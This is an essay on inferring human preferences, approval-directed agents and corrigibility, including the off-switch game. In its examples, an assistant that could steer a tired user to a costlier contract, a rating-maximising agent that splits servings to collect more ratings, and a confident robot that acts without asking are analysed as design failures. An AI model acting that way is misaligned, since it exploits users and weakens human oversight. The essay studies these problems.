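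Partial reversals, in which people act against some of their preferences, are much more plausible than the theory that people consistently choose what they like least, which hardly anyone believes. The discussion under the essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who would rather not drink so much coffee but can't wake up without it. A helper who believed this would help them cut down. One could argue in the same way that people who have never tried heroin are making a mistake by avoiding it, since they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it. Either theory can fit everything people do if it is paired with a suitable account of human irrationality, so almost everyone would reject the theory about heroin for reasons other than the accuracy of its forecasts.

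### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved the general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a human as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the human's rationality, biases and errors. In the coffee example, it is the choice model with its value of β. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the human would do in every situation, so its forecasts are perfect and it has nothing more to learn by watching.

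One theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Perfect forecasts of behaviour therefore don't rule out any reward function.

They also use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show what this means for an agent that has to act. A policy's loss is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for a given reward function. For any policy, some reward function makes this loss at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function. An agent that always serves coffee risks losing 1 on every cup. If it tosses a coin each time, it loses 0.5 per cup on average whichever drink the human prefers, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

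The essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine that starts out pressing button 0 and changes between button 0 and button 1 each time an outsider presses a switch, X. That is its entire program, so anyone can forecast what it will do. One can describe the machine as wanting button 0 pressed, with X as something like coercive brain surgery, or as wanting button 1 pressed, with X as a release from some constraint. One can also say that X changes which button it enjoys. Someone trying to help the machine would keep others from pressing X on the first description, press X once on the second, and have no reason to touch it on the third.

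### Why simpler explanations are not better ones

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help here. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. Given the human's behaviour, a very short addition to the program is enough to produce any of these pairs:

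- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the human actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the human actually does and 0 for anything else.

Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain at least the information in the behaviour, so these three are close to the shortest possible. A sensible account of the human would have to contain more information, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as a mistake, which suggests that the behaviour doesn't contain the answer. This part of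 the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture.

The result about reversed signs is firmer. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite.

One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and the sensible pair would be the shortest in some artificial language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to languages that can express basic operations such as negation briefly. The restriction seems fair, since anyone designing a language to favour the sensible pair would already have to know which pair that was.

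Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planning, which it can't get from observation alone. They regard this as an instance of David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's mistakes.

One could also argue for dropping rewards altogether because a theory without them is simpler. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) holds that people act by completing patterns learned from their social surroundings, and argues that Occam's razor favours this theory over one that also requires a utility function for every context. That may be the better theory of human behaviour, but an agent that accepted it would still need some way to decide which drink to serve.

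### What different kinds of data can identify

Under an assumed choice model, data can rule out a great many reward functions. The number depends on the model and the kind of data. In some cases, the remaining ambiguity is about things a forecaster could check.

Suppose a person can walk to a café or stay at home, and once at the café they can drink a coffee or leave. Here are two descriptions of what they value, with a discount factor of 0.9:

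| Action | Reward (first description) | Reward (second description) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the café | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Drink a coffee at the café | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the café without a drink | 0 | −1 |

Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Drinking beats leaving by 1 in each, and walking to the café for a coffee is worth 0.9 in each. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule. For any function h of the state, one can replace the reward with

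R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

without changing behaviour, where s′ is the next state. In the example, h is 1 at the café and 0 elsewhere. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour can never identify a reward more closely than this, even if the observer knows how the environment works.

If the café has closed and the person has to turn back at the door, the walk is worth nothing on the first description but still 0.9 on the second, so the two descriptions lead to different forecasts. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies their rewards up to a constant. De Finetti could accept this, because the reward function is just a compact way to state forecasts about changed conditions. But the proof assumes the choice model, and reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward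 would go undetected in every environment.

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, such as doing nothing. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions about a new policy.

The choice model also determines whether an observer can learn how much someone prefers one thing to another. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero, it can learn which choice is best, but no method can guarantee that it will learn how much better that choice is. If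 the observer instead assumes that the viewer's choices approach the noisy choice model with a known β, it can learn the rewards themselves, apart from a constant, because the noisy model treats how often the viewer makes each choice as a measure of its value. An agent deciding whether coffee is worth an extra pound would depend heavily on that assumption. The choice of model matters for human comparisons too. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the regret model identifies rewards better than the model based on total reward.

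Constraints can look like preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, points out that someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have children to look after or no transport they can use. Preference and childcare may explain an ordinary week equally well as forecasts, but an agent that assumed preference would leave the person at home, while one that assumed childcare was the obstacle would look for a babysitter.

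Inattention causes a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a person comparing two answers from an AI system. To get the log odds of choosing one answer, the model multiplies the difference in reward by how well the person can detect it, then adds a default tendency. If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that is hard to notice. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the comparisons exactly. Collecting more comparisons or adopting a Bayesian prior doesn't remove the ambiguity.

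In one of Xing's examples, three answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easier to see. The standard reward model, fitted to unlimited data of this kind, ranks B above A. An agent that forecast each comparison separately would predict better than the fitted model, and could see that most people choose A over each of the others. Forecasting is the better guide here, but only if the majority tends to choose the better answer, since the same percentages could arise if B were best and people had a habit of choosing A.

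Xing also found signs that real comparisons don't fit a single reward. In about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, circular preferences accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise. Combining votes from different people can also produce circular preferences, so the finding doesn't show that inattention caused them.

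Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain when these ambiguities matter. The inferred preferences must be the person's real ones if the goal is to learn what the person wants, but if the goal is for a machine to imitate the person, they only need to help with the imitation. Skalse and Abate add that every choice model will be wrong to some extent, because the relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complicated to capture fully. On the forecast reading, a choice model can be wrong only by predicting badly, so a model that forecasts perfectly has no error left to correct.

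### Three rules for acting on one forecast

An agent therefore needs a rule that turns its forecasts into actions. One option is to keep the choice model as a stipulation and go on maximising expected reward, which gives the latent-reward agent. Another option is to give each response y a value v(y), with high values for responses such as praise, and to choose a whole policy π for the responses it will bring:

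choose π to maximise E[v(y₁) + v(y₂) + … | record, π]

This gives the response-maximising agent. The remaining option is to take the action with the highest predicted rating, as the approval-directed agent does.

Suppose the agent can serve a full cup of coffee, a full cup of tea, or half a cup of coffee followed by another half when the person asks. Having to ask is a nuisance with a value of −0.1 to the person. The person rates every serving from 0 to 1, and all the agents forecast a rating of 0.8 for the full coffee, 0.6 for each half cup and 0.4 for the tea. The latent-reward agents have seen one coffee choice, and the one with β = −1 reverses the sign of the nuisance too.

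| Option | Expected reward, β = 1 | Expected reward, β = −1 | Predicted rating of the serving | Predicted total of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cup of coffee | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two half cups of coffee | 0.631 | 0.369 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Full cup of tea | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The three agents can act differently even though none of them has made a forecasting error. The latent-reward agent serves a full cup of coffee if its designers stipulated β = 1, and tea if they stipulated β = −1. The approval-directed agent serves the full cup of coffee. The response-maximising agent serves half cups because it then collects two ratings.

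The designers of the response-maximising agent also have to decide how to combine the responses. If they told it to maximise its average rating, it would serve the full cup. Training on human feedback can produce an agent of roughly this type. Lang and colleagues consider an AI trained on unlimited comparisons from people who see only part of what happens. The training favours whichever policy looks best to those people on average, whatever happens out of their sight.

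The approval-directed agent and the latent-reward agent with β = 1 act the same way here, but they act differently if the person is wrong about how coffee affects their sleep. The three designs can also differ in whether they let people switch them off and whether they try to change people's minds.

Approval-direction also needs a normative assumption, because an agent that always took the lowest-rated action could use the same forecasts. Designers can at least tell the raters to give high numbers to the actions they want, which is easier than working out the direction of someone's preferences from behaviour. The designers still have to assume that the raters understand and follow this instruction.

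Demski's proposal in *Policy Alignment* doesn't require the robot to separate the human's beliefs from their values, but it deliberately leaves human irrationality aside, so the problem remains. Demski accepts that real people's beliefs are probably incoherent, and that the AI would have to work out which parts are irrational and which are "real". Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't settle that kind of judgement.

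### Whether the agent becomes approval-directed

Reading the reward posterior as a forecast doesn't by itself make an agent approval-directed. It changes none of the agent's calculations, so an agent that maximised expected reward before will still do so. To make it approval-directed, someone would have to replace its decision rule.

The forecast reading does allow that replacement. If people actually give the ratings, an approval-directed agent needs only forecasts of things that someone will observe, not a hidden reward. But the same is true of a response-maximising agent, and the two designs differ on the half cups. Giving up hidden rewards is therefore not enough to require either design. A designer who prefers approval-direction needs a further reason, such as a belief that it is safer.

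The forecast reading removes one defence of the latent-reward agent. On the hidden-fact reading, the agents with β = 1 and β = −1 disagree about the human, and at least one of them is wrong. A realist can't discover which by watching the human's choices, but can still argue that people tend to choose what they prefer, citing their own experience of wanting things or a theory of why people have preferences. On the forecast reading, "prefers coffee, with β = 1" and "prefers tea, with β = −1" both mean that the human will choose coffee 73.1% of the time in the long run, so the two agents disagree only about what to serve.

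A designer who chooses β = 1 is then deciding that the agent should give people what they usually choose, with some allowance for error. This is probably a good decision in the case of coffee. The designer can defend it on ethical or practical grounds, but can't say that it describes the human more accurately than β = −1 does.

The allowance for error is part of the same decision. A forecaster can predict that the chess player who blundered into a forced defeat would take the move back if shown the reply, and can test that prediction. But the record would then contain both a move and a retraction. The agent would need a rule, in addition to the forecast, for treating the retraction as the better guide to what the player wants. Most people would readily accept that rule.

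### De Finetti's statistician also needs a utility

A defender of the forecast reading can reply that de Finetti's statistician couldn't make decisions from forecasts alone either. Someone who gives rain a 73% chance still has to consider how much they mind getting wet before deciding whether to carry an umbrella, so two people who agree on the forecast can reasonably decide differently. If every decision needs a utility as well as a probability, the agent is in the same position as any other decision-maker.

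The reply is right that a forecast is never enough for a decision, but the person with the umbrella already knows how much they mind the rain. An assistance-game agent is supposed to learn what matters from its posterior over θ, because its only objective is to satisfy the human's preferences. The parameter θ both predicts the human's choices and determines the value of each outcome, whereas the coin's bias q only predicted tosses. A statistician who stops believing in q can settle bets on the tosses as before, since the payouts depend only on how the coin lands. If the agent's designers stop believing in θ, its forecasts are unaffected, but the reward it maximises no longer refers to anything. They can't repair this by replacing θ with the long-run share, because the share doesn't determine the reward. A share of 73.1% goes with a reward of 1 for coffee if β = 1 and a reward of 0 if β =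 −1.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes a related comparison with physics. No observation could favour general relativity over a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, but nobody needs to choose between them, because both give the same predictions. The choice between two explanations of a person's behaviour, however, matters a great deal if an AI is going to maximise the preferences in one of them. A commenter pointed out that the choice could matter in physics too, because someone who cared about angels might act differently depending on which theory they believed, and their belief would depend only on their prior. A latent-reward agent is in much the same position, because its objective concerns something that its observations can't settle.

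How serious the loss is depends on how much the designers have to specify themselves. They don't have to write out a complete objective, the task assistance games were meant to avoid. For the coffee drinker, they need to specify little more than the sign of β, and the agent can learn the rest from the data. They have to decide much more for people with addictions, people who overlooked an important difference, or people who stay at home because they have no choice. In each case, someone has to say which parts of the person's behaviour the agent should treat as guidance. Designers can leave many of these decisions to a human rater, but then they have to choose the rater and decide what the rater should know and how long the rater should think.

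## Whether a forecast of approval can replace a judgement of value

A designer might hope to avoid these decisions by making approval itself the standard. On this proposal, once the agent knows what a person will approve of, it also knows what is good for them.

Suppose Nadia asks her AI assistant at eleven at night to renew her broadband. The assistant finds a 24-month contract at £30 a month, or £720 in total. Further down the page, the same company offers an identical service at £18 a month, or £432 over two years. Nadia is tired, and the assistant is practically certain that she will approve the more expensive contract if it shows her that one.

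### Reporting, expressing and forecasting approval

According to subjectivism, value judgements report someone's approval, so a person who says "this contract is good for Nadia" is reporting that Nadia, the speaker or people in general approve of it. According to expressivism, which Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard developed in its modern form, the speaker is expressing a favourable attitude to the contract, not describing anyone's attitude. The forecast "Nadia will approve this" differs from both. It expresses no attitude to the contract, and Nadia's answer will show whether it was right.

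These differences matter when people disagree. Suppose one friend of Nadia's calls the contract good and another calls it bad. If each is reporting their own approval or disapproval, both can be telling the truth, and it is hard to see what they disagree about. For an expressivist, they disagree in attitude, because one favours her signing and the other opposes it. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that people who reduce value to ordinary facts can answer this difficulty in the same way expressivists do, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. That would bring subjectivism and expressivism closer together, but neither would treat a value judgement as a forecast.

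Expressivists can allow that beliefs play a part in value judgements. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, suggests that calling an action good expresses both approval of whatever a certain kind of adviser would recommend and a belief that this adviser would recommend the action. The belief doesn't make the judgement true. If you call honesty good because you think God favours it, I can accept that you believe this and still deny that God's favour makes honesty good.

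Suppose the assistant's forecast is perfect. Both friends know that Nadia will approve the more expensive contract, but one of them still thinks the assistant should show her the cheaper one. Their disagreement can't be about whether she will approve. They could also agree on every forecast of what she will say tomorrow or next year and still disagree about which contract to show her. This is a version of G. E. Moore's open question argument, which he aimed at definitions of "good". A common reply is that two terms can refer to the same thing without this being obvious, as "water" and "H₂O" do. The reply may help a subjectivist who thinks that goodness turns out to be some kind of approval. It is less useful to a designer who wants forecasts to replace value judgements, because the forecasts cover both tonight's approval and tomorrow's, and someone would still have to work out which of them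 goodness is.

Nadia may know at nine o'clock that by eleven she will agree to anything, but that doesn't tell her whether to sign the broadband contract either. It might persuade her to leave the decision until morning. In *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, Clarke-Doane (2021) makes the much stronger claim that knowing a moral theory never suffices to settle deliberation about what to do. One can reject that claim and still accept that predicting one's answer doesn't settle what the answer should be.

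### Two ways to follow de Finetti

De Finetti gave up true probabilities and kept predictions, but he did not think that a probability statement was a prediction, or a description of anything. He therefore supports the forecaster less than he might seem to. In *Probabilism* (1989), an essay that first appeared in Italian in 1931, he holds that whatever probability someone gives an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong". He compares probabilities to tastes. Someone who calls castor oil the most delicious drink in the world has horrible taste, but it is unclear what it would mean to say that they are in error.

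A report of one's own beliefs can be wrong. A psychologist could offer bets to a person who claims to be 90% sure of rain and find that they bet like someone who is 60% sure. So if no experience can prove a probability statement wrong, the statement must express the speaker's degree of belief rather than report it. De Finetti's wording isn't always so careful. He also writes that when we call an event probable, we mean that we would be surprised if it didn't happen, which sounds like a report.

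In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz (2025) interprets de Finetti's treatment of chance as a form of expressivism, in which saying that a coin is biased towards heads expresses a pattern in one's expectations about tosses. Schwarz rejects the subjectivist alternative, that such a statement describes the speaker's own beliefs, because people who are unsure of a coin's chance aren't unsure about their own beliefs; if they were, most of science would be a branch of psychology.

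One option is to follow de Finetti strictly, treating the parameter as shorthand and having no beliefs about chance at all. Someone who does this wouldn't say that radium atoms have a half-life. Schwarz calls this an error theory, one that treats a whole area of ordinary talk as mistaken. Schwarz thinks Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms exaggerate when they write that "nothing is lost" by dispensing with objective chance.

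The other way is what Blackburn calls quasi-realism, which tries to earn the right to talk as realists do without accepting their metaphysics. De Finetti's theorem turns exchangeable expectations about tosses into a distribution μ over θ, which here is the coin's chance of heads. Schwarz uses it to define a joint probability for any series with h heads and t tails:

P*(series, θ) = θ^h (1 − θ)^t μ(θ)

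A person can now have beliefs that mix chances with outcomes. With a uniform μ, they give probability 0.5 to the coin being biased towards heads, and 0.375 to it being biased that way and landing heads on the next toss. They can also say that the half-life of radium wouldn't change if physicists changed their minds, because nobody expects atoms to decay differently when that happens. Schwarz also suggests why chances seem so real. Fifty tosses have more than a quadrillion possible sequences, far too many for a brain to store one by one, whereas a distribution over θ may need only two numbers. If brains use a method like this, people will naturally think in terms of chances.

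Applied to rewards, the strict option leaves the agent with only its forecasts and a formula for producing them. The statement "Nadia approved a bad contract" could then only be shorthand for further predictions about Nadia.

The quasi-realist option faces a difficulty with the coffee drinker that it didn't face with coins. Expectations about tosses determine μ, and the chance of heads given θ is θ, so the forecasts settle every belief about chance. For the coffee drinker, the link between θ and behaviour depends on β, and the forecasts are the same whether β is 1 or −1, so the quasi-realist needs something besides the forecasts to settle beliefs about θ.

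An expressivist can add an attitude to the forecast. Schwarz advises expressivists about ethics to start with degrees of belief, and to explain beliefs about a moral parameter as the joint product of beliefs about ordinary facts and attitudes that resemble desires. Suppose the designers favour giving people what they tend to choose. Together with the forecasts after one choice of coffee, this attitude gives a probability of 0.731 that coffee is the better drink for this person. With the same forecasts, the opposite attitude gives tea 0.731. The content of the reward posterior is then partly forecast and partly attitude, and none of it refers to a hidden fact.

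### A mistake the agent can see coming

Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.95 that Nadia will sign the more expensive contract if it shows it to her tonight. If we read that probability as a forecast of her response, her approval is just another response, and we have no basis for calling it a mistake.

Lowering β to reflect that tired people choose less reliably doesn't account for Nadia's choice, because it only moves the predicted choice towards a coin toss, and her choice isn't random. With β = 1, a 0.95 probability of signing implies that the contract is worth about 2.9 more to her than refusing. A modeller could instead add a tendency to say yes when tired. If this adds 5 to the log odds of signing, the same 0.95 implies that the contract is worth about 2.1 less to her than refusing. The assistant might confirm the tendency by watching her agree to all sorts of things late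 at night. It would then predict her very well, but accurate predictions wouldn't establish that the tendency is an error and not part of what she wants in the evenings.

The assistant may also forecast a 0.9 probability that Nadia would refuse the contract at breakfast, with both prices in front of her. It then has two good forecasts that support opposite decisions. Nearly everyone would act on the breakfast forecast. Like the rule for the chess player who takes back a move, this preference is easy to accept but isn't itself a forecast.

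The case is harder if the breakfast conversation never happens. Suppose Nadia signs, never looks at another price, and gives the assistant top marks for two years. All her responses are favourable, so even a perfect forecast of them would not reflect the wasted £288. Few people would accept a human adviser's defence that nothing went wrong because she was content, if the adviser had seen the cheaper offer.

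Armstrong's example of a disputed football match has the same structure. *Learning values, or defining them?* points out that if victory means the official result, a team can win by fouls the referee never saw, and that whether this is acceptable depends on what the definition is for. Likewise, if a good contract is one that the customer approves, a contract can count as good because of something the customer didn't notice.

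### Approval under better conditions

The natural fix is to count the approval Nadia would give under better conditions, such as if she were rested, had seen both prices, and perhaps had time to think. Christiano's proposal already uses the rating the overseer would give an action upon reflection.

Mild versions of this fit de Finetti's approach quite well. Someone could place a conditional bet that Nadia would refuse the more expensive contract if she saw both prices. The company could show both prices to every second customer and count how many refuse that contract, which would be good evidence about Nadia.

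Stronger versions are different because they appeal to a fully informed Nadia, whom nobody will ever meet. In *On the Probability Concept*, de Finetti (1933) objected to defining probability as the limit of a frequency over infinitely many trials, because such a limit is an imaginary event, impossible to check and "absolutely indeterminate". The verdict of a fully informed Nadia seems open to the same objection. It might depend on the order in which she learned everything, and since she never will learn everything, no actual order can settle what the verdict would be.

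Even if these verdicts were available, someone would have to choose between them. Nadia would refuse the more expensive contract if she had a price list and a night's sleep. If she had instead spent a year reflecting on how short life is, she might sign at once, thinking £12 a month a fair price for never having to think about broadband again. Each version of her improves on the tired Nadia in some respect. The assistant could forecast both verdicts perfectly and still not know which to follow.

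Ridge gives more extreme cases, such as an adviser who becomes jaded from learning all the facts. Some people would also insist that an ideal adviser must be altruistic, or care about justice or the word of God. The Muggletonians, a religious sect, held that reason and knowledge were harmful. Ridge reports Richard Holton's argument that they would have seen their fully informed selves as something like Satan, and that it would be arrogant to say they didn't understand words like "good". If all these people understand the word "ideal", choosing among their ideals is a value judgement.

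Passing its own test doesn't show that a standard is the right one, because other standards can pass theirs too. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, considers a version of himself who is very clever and knows all the facts. This improved Lenman would presumably want the actual one to follow the advice of a clever and fully informed Lenman. Lenman also considers a self who conforms entirely to God's commands, and that self would probably recommend doing the same. He doesn't claim that any one ideal is privileged, and adds that a person might reach their ideal state and decide that it was overrated.

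Despite this objection, idealised approval is still very useful in practice. Designers can decide that the assistant should go by what customers would say when rested and shown the alternatives, and hardly anyone would object to that standard for broadband. Nearly all the remaining work is then forecasting what customers would say, though a forecast could not have settled which standard to use.

### Being unsure about value

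If choosing an ideal, or a sign for β, expresses an attitude, we would still like to be able to be unsure about that choice. The agent that began 90% sure that β = 1 keeps at least a 0.1 probability on tea however many coffees it observes. On the hidden-fact reading, that 0.1 is doubt about the human, but on the forecast reading it is hard to say what it could be, because it makes no difference to any forecast. An expressivist could call it doubt about whether to treat people's choices as a guide to what is good for them, but it is unclear whether an attitude can be 90% certain.

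The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 2002 that a forecast of approval can't replace a judgement of value, or at least that expressivists can't explain how it could. Value judgements vary in how confident a person is (certitude), how much value they ascribe to the thing (importance), and how well their confidence would survive new information (robustness). Desires vary only in strength and in how stable that strength is. Stability can represent robustness, but strength then has to represent both certitude and importance, which can vary independently. *Metaethical Implications* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of someone who has little confidence that an autonomous life is of great value, but a lot of confidence that bodily pleasure is of moderate value.

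A reward posterior separates certitude, the probability of each θ, from importance, the size of the reward that θ assigns. A desire with a single strength is more like the average reward. A 10% chance that something is worth 10 and a certainty that it is worth 1 both average 1. As the coffee example showed, an agent that has only the average has no reason to ask the human anything. If Smith is right, reading the posterior as a simple desire would therefore remove one of the main attractions of assistance games.

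Blackburn answers that someone who wonders whether an act is wrong is wondering what attitude they would take to it if they were improved in various ways. In Lenman's detailed version of this idea, certitude is a person's confidence that their improved self would want them to do something, and importance is how strongly that self would want it. For example, Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would like him to stop smoking, but has no idea whether that self thinks it is time he got married.

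This account supplies the missing structure, but MacAskill and colleagues object that the structure is the wrong kind, because what an improved self would want is an empirical question. A person could be certain of the answer and still doubt whether it is right to do what that self wants, and the account doesn't allow for this doubt. When applied to the reward posterior, it turns the probabilities into forecasts of idealised responses, and an attitude determines which ideal is used. It therefore leaves out the 0.1 that remained after all those coffees.

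Ridge, whose 2003 account is similar, acknowledges the gap but thinks it is small because it affects only a person's confidence in their whole conception of the good. Ridge doubts that ordinary people have degrees of confidence about that. This is reasonable for everyday moral talk, but less reassuring for someone building an agent, who has to decide how to treat every choice a person makes.

Ridge later tried to fill the gap by making certitude depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow the ideal adviser, relative to their other desires. MacAskill and colleagues reply that falling in love would then make people less sure of their moral views, because it strengthens their other desires. Measuring the absolute strength of the desire to follow the adviser avoids this, but then a bout of depression could eliminate someone's moral certainty.

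Andrew Sepielli's account starts with a more structured attitude, which Mark Schroeder calls "being for". To think that murder is wrong is to be for blaming people who commit it. Certitude is how strongly a person is for blaming, and importance is how severe the blame is. For example, someone can be strongly for mildly blaming people who don't pay taxes, and weakly for severely blaming people who eat factory-farmed chicken. This separates certitude from importance, which Smith said a desire would combine.

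MacAskill and colleagues raise several objections to Sepielli's proposal. A listless person may be less strongly for blaming anyone without having changed their moral opinions. If a demon threatens your family unless you are for blaming people who break promises, you have an excellent reason to be for it that has nothing to do with whether promises matter. Probabilities also have a maximum of 1, so degrees of being for something need a maximum too. Sepielli supplies one by saying that everybody is fully for "blaming or not blaming". But then anyone who slightly doubts that an act is wrong must prefer "blaming or not blaming" to blaming, and it is hard to understand what that preference would be.

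Philosophers have kept proposing alternatives. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* takes up Spinoza's remark that vacillation is to the emotions what doubt is to the imagination, and considers whether being torn between attitudes is the feature Smith overlooked. John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder offered two accounts, and Bykvist and Olson (2017) reject both in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*. Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020) still describe the problem as a difficult challenge in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*. Krister Bykvist co-wrote all three critical works discussed here, so their verdicts are not independent.

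Many people say that certainty about a fact consists in what a person would stake on it, and some expressivists would say the same about certainty in values. De Finetti could hardly have accepted the claim about values, since nobody can settle a bet on whether lying is wrong.

In *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty*, Schwarz criticises Bob Beddor's proposal that a moral belief is a relation between a person's factual beliefs and their actual preferences. On this view, anyone who knew their own beliefs and preferences could never be unsure what ought to be done. Schwarz would rather let people have degrees of belief about moral and factual propositions together, as if there were moral facts, and then explain how such a system could arise in a world that contains only ordinary facts, and he asks whether anyone has tried this.

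That sketch is the best prospect for a reward posterior that is neither about a hidden fact nor merely a forecast. It already works in the simple case, where the designers are wholly in favour of β = 1. All the uncertainty in the 0.731 comes from the forecasts, and the attitude only determines which drink the number counts in favour of. The 90% agent is harder to account for. One could read its 0.9 as ambivalence, nine parts in favour of going by people's choices and one part against, which fits the fact that no choice ever changes the ratio. But people who are unsure what is good usually think there is something they could find out or work out, and a fixed ratio of attitudes doesn't capture that.

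An expressivist must also say whose attitude the posterior expresses. When Nadia calls the contract bad, she expresses her own attitude. If the assistant's posterior expresses an attitude, it is the assistant's or its designers', although an assistance game is meant to make the agent serve the human's preferences. If the posterior is instead about Nadia's attitudes, it is a belief about a hidden fact of her psychology or a forecast of what she will do. So designers can adopt the expressivist reading only if they admit that the posterior contains some of their own attitudes, and those who stipulated β = 1 have already put one there.

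## Whether the agent still lets humans correct it

Designers who put some of their own attitudes into an agent may choose badly, so people need to be able to stop the agent. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. One argument for assistance games is that they make agents corrigible without a special rule, because an agent that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let the person decide. That argument relies on the hidden reward, so it may fail if the reward posterior is only a forecast of human responses.

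### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

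A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. The larger of the two is never less than U and never less than 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs preserves both inequalities, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both. It is better than acting because the human may prevent a harmful action, and better than switching off because the human may allow a good one.

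The theorem requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the human instead allows the action with a fixed probability p regardless of U, waiting is worth p × E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. The robot gains from having an off switch only if it treats a press as evidence about U.

Russell illustrates the theorem in *Human Compatible* with Rob, an AI assistant that is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

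*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers a more confident Rob, who thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. The theorem still holds, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5. If having to read and answer the question makes Alice worse off by more than 0.5, Rob will book without asking.

It is hard to keep an agent open to correction without making it somewhat less useful. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that would be safe but practically useless, because it asks whether to switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) Designers could also make a robot ask more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants,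 but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that this reduces its value to people, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

### What utility means without a hidden fact

In the hotel example, U is a fact about Alice. On the forecast reading, Rob's beliefs about U have to be predictions of her responses, and the obvious one is that she will approve with probability 0.9. Rob can't decide whether to ask from that probability alone. If the hotels she would refuse were worth −50 to her on average instead of −5, the probability of approval would still be 0.9, but asking would beat booking by 5 instead of 0.5.

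Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that five numbers determine the best choice, whatever the robot believes and however the human errs. They are the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. If asking is free, it is better than acting when

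P(bad) × P(human stops it | bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(human stops it | good) × average gain

A forecaster can define the gains and losses in terms of other responses. U could be the most Alice would pay for the hotel or, if negative, the most she would pay to avoid it. Offering her the hotel at various prices would test a prediction of U. "Alice is rational" would then mean that she refuses a hotel exactly when she would pay to avoid it, which is also testable. The theorem still holds, because its proof uses only arithmetic about averages and doesn't depend on what U stands for.

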